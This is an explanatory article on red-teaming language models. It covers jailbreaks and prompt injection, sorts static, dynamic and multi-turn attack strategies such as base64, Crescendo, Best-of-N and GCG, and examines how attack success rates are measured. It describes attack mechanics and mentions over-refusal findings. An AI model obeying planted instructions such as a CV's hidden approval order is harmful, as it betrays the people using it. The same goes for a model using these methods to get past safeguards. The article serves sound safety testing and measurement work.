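# Static, Dynamic and Multi-Turn Attack Strategies in Red Teaming of Language Models

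## Red teaming and the delivery of an attack

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from Cold War simulations for the United States military in the early 1960s, in which the red side stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for authorised break-ins, and AI companies now use it for the testing of language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

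A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, a definition that OpenAI quotes in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to *Red teaming*, an OpenAI page for developers, an ordinary evaluation measures whether a system behaves as intended, while a red team looks at what happens when people abuse it. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on scope, structure or criteria. It adds that some exercises may be more for show than for reducing risk, and that many testers look only at the model and neglect the product around it.

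Humans did most red teaming at first. They are good at it but expensive, and Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that crowd workers tend to reuse the same few templates. Much red teaming is therefore now automated, with one language model writing attacks on another.

### Refusals and filters

A language model that has only been pretrained on a large amount of text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, most simply by continuing the training on harmful queries paired with refusals, so that the model learns which cues call for a refusal. Some of these cues are innocent words that happened to appear in the harmful queries, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, to them.

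In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured both effects on small open models. They trained each model in three ways: imitating good answers, imitating answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, where the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded, plain requests and simple disguises | Attacks that succeeded, adversarially written requests | Harmless requests refused |
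|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Training nearly eliminated success on the first set of requests, but about one in five requests in the second set still succeeded. This suggests that how a request is made matters, but the evidence is weak because the two sets also ask for different things.

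OpenAI's researchers ran into a cleaner case. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put the same technical question to the company's o3 model in two wordings. The model answered in full when nothing in the wording pointed to a bad purpose, and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. They blame the training, which had taught the model to sort requests into two bins, comply or refuse, according to the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5 they moved the attention to the answer. During training each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

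r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is (s = 0), and a curt refusal earns little because h is low. The model does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe, or by declining and pointing somewhere useful. One side effect for red teams is that "it didn't refuse" no longer tells them much.

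A content filter is a further layer of defense that can block a message or a reply even when the model's training has failed. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

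That first version examined messages and replies separately, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, which reads each reply together with the message that produced it. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%. In 198,000 attempts, its red teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Still, the company does not seem to regard the job as finished. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on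 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People constantly confuse these two terms. It helps to ask who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own safeguards by finding an input that gets it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone attacks an application built on a model. The application combines its builder's instructions with text from elsewhere into one prompt. The attacker writes part of that other text, and the model follows it instead of the builder's or user's instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, argues that there is no prompt injection unless someone combines trusted and untrusted text (Willison, 2024).

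The label "jailbreak" can matter a lot. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had to switch the model off for every customer. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, as defenders do every day.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text where the application will later read it, and may never touch the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to approve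 it for interview. The victim is the recruiter, who is also the only person using the system.

The title of that post refers to an older attack, in which hostile text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can properly prevent this attack by telling the database which parts of a query are data and can never be commands. Language models have no equivalent defence, because they predict the next piece of text from a single stretch of input with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability completely. Blocking known attack phrases is a poor substitute, since an attacker can always reword them.

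The two kinds can overlap, as when a planted document contains a jailbreak, but they call for different defences. Training a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions does not protect the recruiter, because approving a CV is an ordinary task for a model.

### One test from beginning to end

A red-team test has a goal and a delivery strategy. The goal is the forbidden behaviour the team is trying to obtain, stated without disguise, and the delivery strategy is the procedure that turns that goal into messages. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool to which OpenAI refers developers, uses roughly this division. In Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, "plugins" generate adversarial inputs for a given kind of weakness, and "strategies" determine how those inputs reach the target, which is the model or application under test. Plugins don't correspond exactly to goals, because their output already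 has some wording, and wording is part of the delivery. But separating the two still allows a fair comparison of strategies. If the plugin's requests stay the same and only the strategy changes, any consistent difference in results should come from the delivery.

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions. The shop's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, include a staff discount code, so that the assistant can recognise it, and an order never to reveal it. A customer who attacked the shop by getting the assistant to reveal the code would be using a direct prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, because the model's developer never trained the model to protect this code.

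The tester first gives the tool a target, a description of what the assistant is for, and a choice of plugins and strategies. A plugin then writes a request, such as a customer asking for the staff code. Promptfoo's "basic" strategy sends the request unchanged, which provides a baseline. Another strategy might first convert the request to base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The assistant then replies, perhaps saying politely that it can't share staff codes and mentioning the newsletter offer.

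The judge then decides whether the attacker got what the goal describes. In Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the judge is a language model, but it could be a person or a simple rule. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found specialised classifiers in 39, language models as judges in 35, searches for refusal phrases in 14 and human annotators in 13, with many papers combining them. A judge can make mistakes even in the discount code example. A rule that searches the reply for the exact code will miss it if the assistant spells it backwards, and a language model that doesn't know the real code may count an invented one as a leak.

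Judges make such mistakes in practice. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (February 2026), the security firm NVISO built a deliberately weak chatbot and used Promptfoo to test whether an ordinary user could talk it into actions reserved for administrators. The chatbot initially passed 93.33% of the tests. The tester then read the replies and found one successful attack that the judge had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. A drop that large from one reply implies that there were about fifteen tests.

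If the judge finds no leak, the tool can stop, or it can use the refusal to write a better request and continue until it succeeds or reaches a limit. NVISO points out that resending the same message may also work, even after several failures, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

### Access and memory

A tester's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer using the shop's chat window does. With white-box access, the tester can also see the model's internals, especially its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Purpura and colleagues, who call the two closed-box and open-box, explain that white-box access permits gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker calculates how changes to the prompt would affect the model's output and uses the results to search for a prompt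 that works. The resulting prompt is usually gibberish, and filters that look for improbable text often catch it. Still, some of these prompts also work on other models to which the attacker has only black-box access. The shop's own tester probably has a level of access between the two, knowing the system prompt but renting the model from a company that does not share the weights.

Whether the application keeps earlier messages matters as much. A stateless application treats each message alone. If the shop's assistant works this way, it answers a customer's fifth message without seeing the first four, so there is no point in building up to a request gradually. A stateful application carries earlier messages or stored notes into later replies, usually by sending the model the transcript again with every new message. An attacker can use this because earlier replies become part of the text from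 which the model predicts the next one. The history can also help the defence. Promptfoo lists the ability to detect patterns across messages as an advantage of stateful applications, and manipulation of the stored state as a risk.

These differences underlie the usual division of delivery strategies into three types. A static strategy applies a fixed transformation or template to the request, regardless of the target's replies. A dynamic strategy revises a single message based on the target's earlier replies and starts a new conversation for each attempt. A multi-turn strategy spreads the attack over several messages in one conversation, so it requires a target that retains the earlier messages.

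Promptfoo ranks multi-turn strategies as the most successful, followed by dynamic and then static ones, but some of its estimates don't fit this order. It estimates a gain of 10–20% for a multi-turn strategy that imitates a mischievous user, and 20–30% for base64, a static strategy.

Rankings like this use the attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form, ASR is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so an assistant that leaks its code in 5 attempts out of 100 has an ASR of 5%. Wan and colleagues found it in 66 of the 76 papers they examined. The definition will need refining because it doesn't specify who the judge is, or whether the 100 attempts had 100 different goals or repeated the same one.

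## What separates static, dynamic and multi-turn attacks

Promptfoo's ranking includes an "ASR increase" for nearly every strategy it offers, apparently the gain over sending the plain request. Promptfoo defines the three types much as above and adds that dynamic and multi-turn strategies use an attacker model, a language model that writes or revises the attack messages. As of August 2026, it listed these increases, among others.

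| Promptfoo's category | Strategies | ASR increase |
|---|---|---|
| Static | camelCase, text hidden in emoji | 0–5% |
| Static | Base64, Morse code, Pig Latin, well-known jailbreak templates | 20–30% |
| Dynamic | GCG (a suffix computed from a model's gradients) | 0–10% |
| Dynamic | Best-of-N (random variations), Citation, Math Prompt | 40–60% |
| Dynamic | Iterative refinement, tree search, Composite Jailbreaks | 60–80% |
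| Dynamic | Meta-Agent | 70–90% |
| Multi-turn | Mischievous User | 10–20% |
| Multi-turn | Crescendo, GOAT, Hydra, Goblin | 70–90% |

Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. In GOAT, an attacker model picks from a set of techniques at each turn.

Mischievous User, which keeps trying new phrasings over several turns, doesn't fit the ranking, and neither do Meta-Agent and Retry. Meta-Agent learns which kinds of attack work on a target but sends only single messages, and it ties with the best multi-turn strategies. Promptfoo also lists 50–70% for Retry, which resends test cases that the application previously failed. Because those cases have already worked once, a high figure is expected and has little to do with how the attack is delivered.

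### Where the numbers come from

Promptfoo gives very little basis for these ranges. It lists no models, goals or numbers of attempts. In an August 2025 copy of the underlying file on the code-hosting site DagsHub, each range is text typed by hand next to the strategy's description. A year later, the range was the same for every strategy in both versions, although the models people test had changed a good deal. Base64 stayed at 20–30%, even though Promptfoo says developers often patch their models against static attacks.

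According to Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming*, multi-turn attacks "routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks". It is also unclear whether this is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the shop's assistant gives away its discount code in 10 of 100 plain requests, 70–90% more, taken literally, would mean 17 to 19 leaks, while an increase of 70–90 percentage points would mean 80 to 100.

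Promptfoo's own measurements fit the ranges better if the ranges are read as percentage points rather than relative increases. On 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Promptfoo attacked the model and reported success rates of 4.3% with no strategy, 61.0% with single-turn strategies and 78.5% with multi-turn ones. The gains were about 57 and 74 points, whereas the relative increase for multi-turn strategies was over 1,700%. But this was a quick test of one model, and the ranges were already in place before it, so they can't have come from it.

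A few of the ranges can be compared with other figures. Promptfoo's *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* reports that about 2% of GCG suffixes work on models like OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), which may explain the 0–10% range. Other ranges are well below the published results. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2025) reported success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, with 10,000 variations per request. Promptfoo lists 40–60%, perhaps because it assumes far fewer tries or because somebody lowered the figure based on experience.

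Promptfoo advises readers in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* to treat an ASR as "directional, not comparable" if its source leaves out details such as the number of tries, the prompts and the judge. Promptfoo's own list of ASR ranges leaves out all of these. The ranges are best read as rough guesses from people who run these attacks often. They are useful for deciding what to try first, but they are poor evidence that one category works better than another.

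### Two questions behind the labels

Even with better numbers, the labels would still mix up two questions. One is whether the attacker's next message depends on the target's earlier replies. The other is whether the target sees the earlier exchange when it replies.

Some notation makes the difference exact. Call the goal g, the attacker's messages m₁, m₂ and so on, and the target's replies r₁, r₂ and so on. In a static strategy

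m = T(g),

where T is a fixed transformation such as base64. No reply appears in the formula. In a dynamic strategy, the attacker's third message is

m₃ = A(g, m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂),

where A is the attacker's procedure for writing messages. The target, M, still answers each message by itself, so r₃ = M(m₃). In a conversation such as Crescendo, the attacker's formula stays the same and the target's changes to

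r₃ = M(m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, m₃).

In other words, a dynamic attacker remembers and its target doesn't, while in Crescendo both remember. That leaves one more combination.

| | Target sees only the current message | Target sees the earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Next message ignores the replies** | Static: a request in base64 | Scripted conversation: prepared questions in a fixed order |
| **Next message depends on the replies** | Dynamic: a request that an attacker model rewords after each refusal | Adaptive conversation: Crescendo, GOAT |

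Promptfoo's three categories don't cover scripted conversations, because its static strategies send a single message and its multi-turn strategies need an attacker agent. For example, a tester could write three questions for the shop's assistant in advance (which discounts there are, who gets the staff discount and what a staff code looks like) and send them in that order whatever the assistant answers.

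Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing AI agents, includes a published attack of this kind called Bad Likert Judge. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes how the attack gives the target the role of rating texts for harmfulness, then asks it for an example of each rating. The script uses no attacker model and consists of a set-up message, a request for the examples and, by default, two follow-ups.

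A multi-turn attack may be scripted or adaptive (the right column), and an adaptive attack can be single-turn or multi-turn (the bottom row).

The missing cell matters for experiments because it helps separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of conversation history. A tester who compares base64 with Crescendo changes both at once, so if Crescendo succeeds more often, either or both could be the reason. A scripted conversation keeps the history but doesn't adapt. Comparing it with Crescendo would still be imperfect, since a script and an attacker model will send different prompts.

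Attacks in the same cell can also differ widely in strength. Mischievous User and Crescendo are both adaptive conversations, but Promptfoo puts them at opposite ends of its range. An attack's strength presumably depends a lot on what the attacker model tries to do in the conversation.

Disguises such as base64 are separate from these distinctions, because any message in any of the four cells could be in base64. Base64 is static when a tester uses it alone, but Promptfoo also lets testers chain strategies, for example by refining a request and then encoding the result, and its Goblin strategy inserts encodings into a conversation.

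### Who writes the message

Whether an attack needs a language model to write its messages is separate from whether it adapts, but people easily confuse the two. Promptfoo's definitions combine them. It defines static strategies as needing no attacker model and dynamic ones as using a model to refine a request over several tries, but some of the strategies it calls dynamic don't fit that definition.

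Promptfoo's *Authority-based Jailbreaking* describes the Citation strategy, which wraps a request in a reference to an academic article. Promptfoo's *Math Prompt Strategy* describes Math Prompt, which translates the request into the notation of set theory and algebra. Inventing a plausible article or doing the translation may well require a language model. But both strategies are static because the rewriting is finished before the target answers, so the attack is still m = T(g) with a more sophisticated T.

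An attack can adapt without an attacker model. Human red teamers do this all the time. A very short program could too, for example by asking about the newsletter if the shop's assistant mentions it, and about opening hours if the assistant refuses.

"Dynamic" can also describe attacks tailored to the application under test. Klein (2025), in *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, writes of "dynamically generating attacks" in this sense. A tool can do this before it sends its first message, so this differs from adapting to the application's replies.

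Using a model to write the attack affects the cost and introduces a way for the test to go wrong that can't happen with a fixed script. An attacker model with strong safety training may decline to write the attack. If the tool sent that refusal to the target, the target would answer it harmlessly and appear to have resisted. Strands Agents therefore checks every message from an attacker model for signs of refusal. If it finds any, it stops the attack and, unless an earlier turn had already succeeded, reports an error rather than a successful defence.

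### Random variations and reused suffixes

Best-of-N sends random variations of a request, with scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one works. Promptfoo calls it dynamic, but its *Best-of-N (BoN) Jailbreaking Strategy* explains that the tool generates the variations randomly and tests up to three at the same time by default. The tool uses the replies only to decide when to stop, not to word later messages.

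A strategy counts as dynamic only if the target's replies shape what the attacker sends next. Stopping at the first success doesn't qualify. It saves money, but the attack succeeds on exactly the same goals as it would if the tool sent every planned variation. Best-of-N is therefore a static strategy with a large number of attempts. So is SequentialBreak in the Strands Agents kit, which tries up to five fixed templates and stops at the first that succeeds.

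Promptfoo's sorting accounts for some of the apparent advantage of dynamic strategies in its ranking. If Best-of-N, Citation and Math Prompt move to the static category, that category's top figure rises from 20–30% to 40–60%, and much of the gap between static and dynamic closes. Composite Jailbreaks, at 60–80%, is harder to place because it combines several techniques in one prompt but also makes repeated attempts.

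A suffix made with GCG can change category between its creation and its later use. The search for this string of text adapts to the model whose weights the attacker has, although it uses gradients where a dynamic strategy would use replies. The attacker may later add the finished string, unchanged, to requests for a different model, which is a static attack. *Auxiliary Attacks*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT, separates the two steps. One job generates suffixes, and the tester later attaches them to a prompt.

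Whether an attack is static, dynamic or multi-turn depends on how it is used against a particular target. If someone saves a prompt that a refinement loop discovered and sends it again later, the later use is a static attack. Sending it may take little effort, but finding it can take thousands of calculations that a count of attempts doesn't include.

An attacker can also carry what it learns from one goal to another. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* describes an attacker agent with a memory that lasts for the whole scan, so it can reuse tactics that worked on earlier test cases. Its opening message on a new goal may therefore depend on replies from other conversations. This means the results from a scan of 100 goals aren't independent, and the order of the goals could affect the total.

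### What the target actually sees

A multi-turn attack requires a real earlier exchange with the target. An attacker can instead write a fake dialogue and paste it into a single message. Some of SequentialBreak's templates do roughly this, by hiding the request among harmless ones in a dialogue that they ask the target to complete. Such an attack has only one turn, and it is static if the text is a fixed template.

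The distinction is less clear when the application stores nothing. Promptfoo writes that multi-turn strategies require a stateful application, but its own Hydra strategy resends the entire transcript with each new message by default, partly so that it can attack applications that keep no history. *Multi-turn Attack Support*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same arrangement in the company's product. If the target accepts a list of past messages, each labelled with its speaker, this is an ordinary conversation, no matter whose computer stores the list.

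If the target accepts only one block of text, a transcript of a real conversation reaches it in the same form as an invented dialogue. Identical text gives the model identical input, whether or not it wrote the replies. The real conversation still helps the attacker because it supplies replies that this target has produced, whereas an invented dialogue may include replies that the target would have refused to write and may not continue from.

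A refinement loop raises the opposite problem, because the target may retain earlier attempts when the tester assumes it doesn't. Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* shows a setting that gives each attempt a new session identifier, so earlier attempts can't influence later ones. Without a fresh session, an application that stores conversations will receive the second wording right after its own refusal of the first, and the attack the tester thinks is dynamic becomes an adaptive conversation.

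Separate tries of a single-turn attack have probably shared a session in some past tests. The change history of Promptfoo's *redteam-chatbot (Red teaming a Multi-turn Chatbot)* includes a mid-2025 change that made single-turn strategies create a new session identifier for each try, which suggests that earlier runs could share one. It is hard to guess how this would bias the results, because a string of refusals might make the target more likely to refuse again, while a longer conversation might make it more likely to comply. A tester can check for the problem by mentioning a harmless word such as "pineapple" in one try and asking for it in the next.

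Even careful documentation can blur the line between dynamic and multi-turn attacks. Strands Agents lists PAIR, a well-known refinement attack, among its multi-turn conversations, but according to the same documentation, the tool resets the target to its starting state before each new try. PAIR in this form is dynamic by the definitions above, because the attacker goes through several rounds but each conversation with the target has only one.

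Backtracking falls between the two columns of the table. When the target refuses, the tool deletes that turn from the conversation and tries another message. The attacker can use the refusal to choose what to send next, but the history given to the target contains no refusals. In the notation used earlier, the reply is r = M(h, m), where m is the new message and h is the part of the exchange the attacker has kept. The attack is a normal conversation if h contains every turn, and a dynamic attack if h is empty. The target's memory can therefore include all, some or none of the exchange, and the attacker often controls how much. The final transcript can also understate the attacker's effort, since five turns without a refusal may have taken a dozen messages.

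Not every target lets an attacker delete a turn. Some chat products let users edit an earlier message, which has much the same effect, but an application that keeps its own record may offer no way to delete from it. Promptfoo's Hydra can backtrack up to ten times by default when it resends the transcript itself, but that limit is set to zero when the target stores the conversation. Deleting a turn also can't undo an action the target has already taken, such as a refund issued by the shop's assistant. Strands Agents' version of Crescendo by default never backtracks past a turn in which the target used a tool. Two testers can therefore both report results for "Hydra" or "Crescendo" even though refusals stayed in the conversation history in one test and were removed in the other.

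## What an attack success rate measures

Two equally good attacks can get very different ASRs if one gets more tries or a different judge scores it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem by comparing red teaming with drug trials. Researchers in a trial use the survival rate among their own patients to estimate the chance of survival for patients in general. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be invalid, however carefully the researchers measured each, because these are different probabilities. An ASR is also an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often compare estimates of different things.

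They call the underlying probability α. Four choices determine it:

- the goals, meaning the whole range of forbidden behaviours that the tester's list is supposed to represent
- the attacker's conditions, such as access to the model, its settings and the computation available
- the success criterion, meaning what a reply must contain to count
- the aggregation, meaning how the results of several tries at a goal become one result

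A tester of the online shop's assistant could set only the staff discount code as a goal, or add unauthorised refunds. The tester could also count a hint about the code's format as a success or a failure. Each combination of these choices has its own α, and none is the "true" one.

Lists of goals need more checking than they usually get. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues (2024) asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A model that answers such questions gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong. Lists can also repeat the same request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests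 for bomb-making instructions among the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular list, so a single weakness can count 24 times. Developers can also train a model against a fixed list, which is one reason Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, prefer to give the attacker a written policy and let it find its own examples.

An attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how attempts are aggregated, which is easy to overlook. Despite the name, most published ASRs are shares of goals achieved, not of attacks that succeeded, and a goal often counts as achieved if any one of several tries worked. Suppose a tester tries two templates on each of 100 goals. One template works on goals 1 to 40 and the other on goals 41 to 70. The ASR is 70% if either template may succeed, 40% if the tester reports only the better template, and 35% if every attempt counts separately. Chouldechova and colleagues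 found the term "Top-1" used for both of the first two calculations.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 392, even though the attack is no more effective per attempt.

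A test with many goals averages this expression over the goals, each with its own p. The average p alone does not determine the result. Suppose two targets each fail on 5% of single attempts. Target A has p = 0.05 on every goal, while target B has p = 0.5 on a tenth of the goals and p = 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | ASR on target A | ASR on target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
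| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

Repeated attacks soon succeed on all of Target B's weak goals, and further attempts on those goals achieve nothing new. Target A is slightly weak on every goal, so an attacker who keeps trying succeeds on almost all of them. For a given average p, repetition helps the attacker more when the weakness is spread more evenly over the goals.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Google's Gemma-2-9B, using 100 goals and 100 attempts at each. The first defence, which has the model assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The second, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker achieved 12 goals against the first defence and 10 against the second. The percentages imply roughly 20 successes spread over 12 goals for the first defence, and roughly 440 concentrated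 on 10 goals for the second. The first defence looks about twenty times better per attempt, but an attacker with 100 tries at each goal achieved a similar number of goals against both.

A tester who keeps all the results can report more than one budget without running the test again. If k of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

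1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, an attacker allowed 10 would have succeeded about 19% of the time. Averaging over goals gives the whole curve from one try to M.

Both formulas assume that the attempts differ, but Zhang and colleagues discovered that some of theirs didn't. They had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model set to choose its most likely reply every time, so the 100 attempts were in effect one. They fixed the setting, reran everything, and now recommend routinely counting the distinct replies per goal. This check can raise a false alarm, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same canned message also produces identical replies.

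### Unequal budgets in published comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues' first case study is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Meta's Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for GCG, the attack that computes a suffix from the model's gradients. But Generation Exploitation generated 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG had only one reply per goal, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. Huang and colleagues could have given GCG a similar chance by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes it produced along the way.

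The settings mattered less than Huang and colleagues had thought. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies per prompt under each setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steeply with temperature. With little randomness, a prompt works nearly every time or nearly never, as on target B. More randomness lowers the chance of success for many prompts that used to work, but gives many that used to fail a small chance, so the model becomes more like target A.

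Chu and colleagues tried each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 times per goal, but their baseline was a single plain request per goal. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak reached an ASR of 88%, most of the others stayed below 60%, and the baseline was 31%. In their last case study, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a high temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 83% without any attack.

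This comparison doesn't show that the jailbreaks were worthless. The two teams used different judges, the 160 requests include the one about dating apps, and replies at such a high temperature are often garbled, which might have caused errors in judging. But a jailbreak given 50 tries should outperform a plain request given 50 tries, and Chu and colleagues' baseline didn't test that.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. They compared a static strategy, a fixed science-fiction template, with a dynamic one that keeps rewording the request. On the small open model Vicuna, rewording had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the template, when it had up to 25 replies per goal and the template had one. When both had up to five, the template had a success rate of 66%, against 16% for rewording.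 The change also cut the rewording method from five separate starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, and the experiment covered only 50 goals and one run. The first result alone would suggest that adapting to the target doubles the success rate.

Such comparisons still appear. Hu and colleagues list ten attacks on GPT-4o in one table, including PAIR, a refinement attack, at 39.0% and Best-of-N at 88.7%. The table shows whether each attack uses one turn or several and whether people can read its prompts, but not how many tries it was given. The Best-of-N figure matches the published result for 10,000 tries.

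### Best-of-N and its scaling

Best-of-N repeatedly attacks a model with random variations of a single request. Hughes and colleagues ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 variations the ASR was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. For GPT-4o, 100 variations gave an ASR of 50% and cost about $9.

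These were 2024 models, and Anthropic has since added the classifiers described earlier, so the percentages are history. The shape of the curve may last longer. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of variations and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures correspond to a b of about 0.28, which means that −log(ASR) falls by nearly half whenever N grows tenfold. From the first 1,000 variations, the formula predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

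The formula describes the curve without explaining it. If every goal had the same p, the share of goals still standing would be (1 − p)^N, which shrinks much faster than the curve that Hughes and colleagues observed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the slower progress by differences between goals. The easy ones fall early and the attacker is left with harder and harder ones. They assume that p varies over the goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive that for large N

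1 − ASR ≈ c × N^(−b).

When the ASR is close to 100%, this formula is nearly the same as the earlier one. The exponent b now has a meaning, because it depends on how many goals have a p close to zero. Using 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The ranking of two attacks can also change as N grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

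*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. In Biroli's model, very hard goals are rarer than Feng and colleagues assume, so the exponent slowly rises with N, and a forecast with a fixed exponent will be too low for a very persistent attacker. Biroli tested this on five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of scrambling letters, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But Hughes and colleagues had noticed that their own forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often, which is consistent with Biroli's account.

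Hughes and colleagues found that, with 500 tries at an ordinary temperature of 1, the random variations achieved between 3.5 and 22 times the ASR of plain resampling, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% from plain requests, but they used an older, smaller model at twice the temperature, which may explain why resampling did so well. The strength of resampling as a baseline varies by target, so a tester has to measure it each time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline. It is particularly useful for dynamic and multi-turn strategies because it shows what an attacker can achieve with the same number of messages without adapting to the replies.

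### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has been perfect. A real judge makes two kinds of error, and for one attempt per goal their effect on the average result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true probability that an attempt succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If 5% of attempts really succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false positives.

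Using the same judge for every target doesn't make the ASRs comparable, because the judge's error rates can differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets whose true α is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one target's replies, and 76% and 16% on the other's. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% ASR on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

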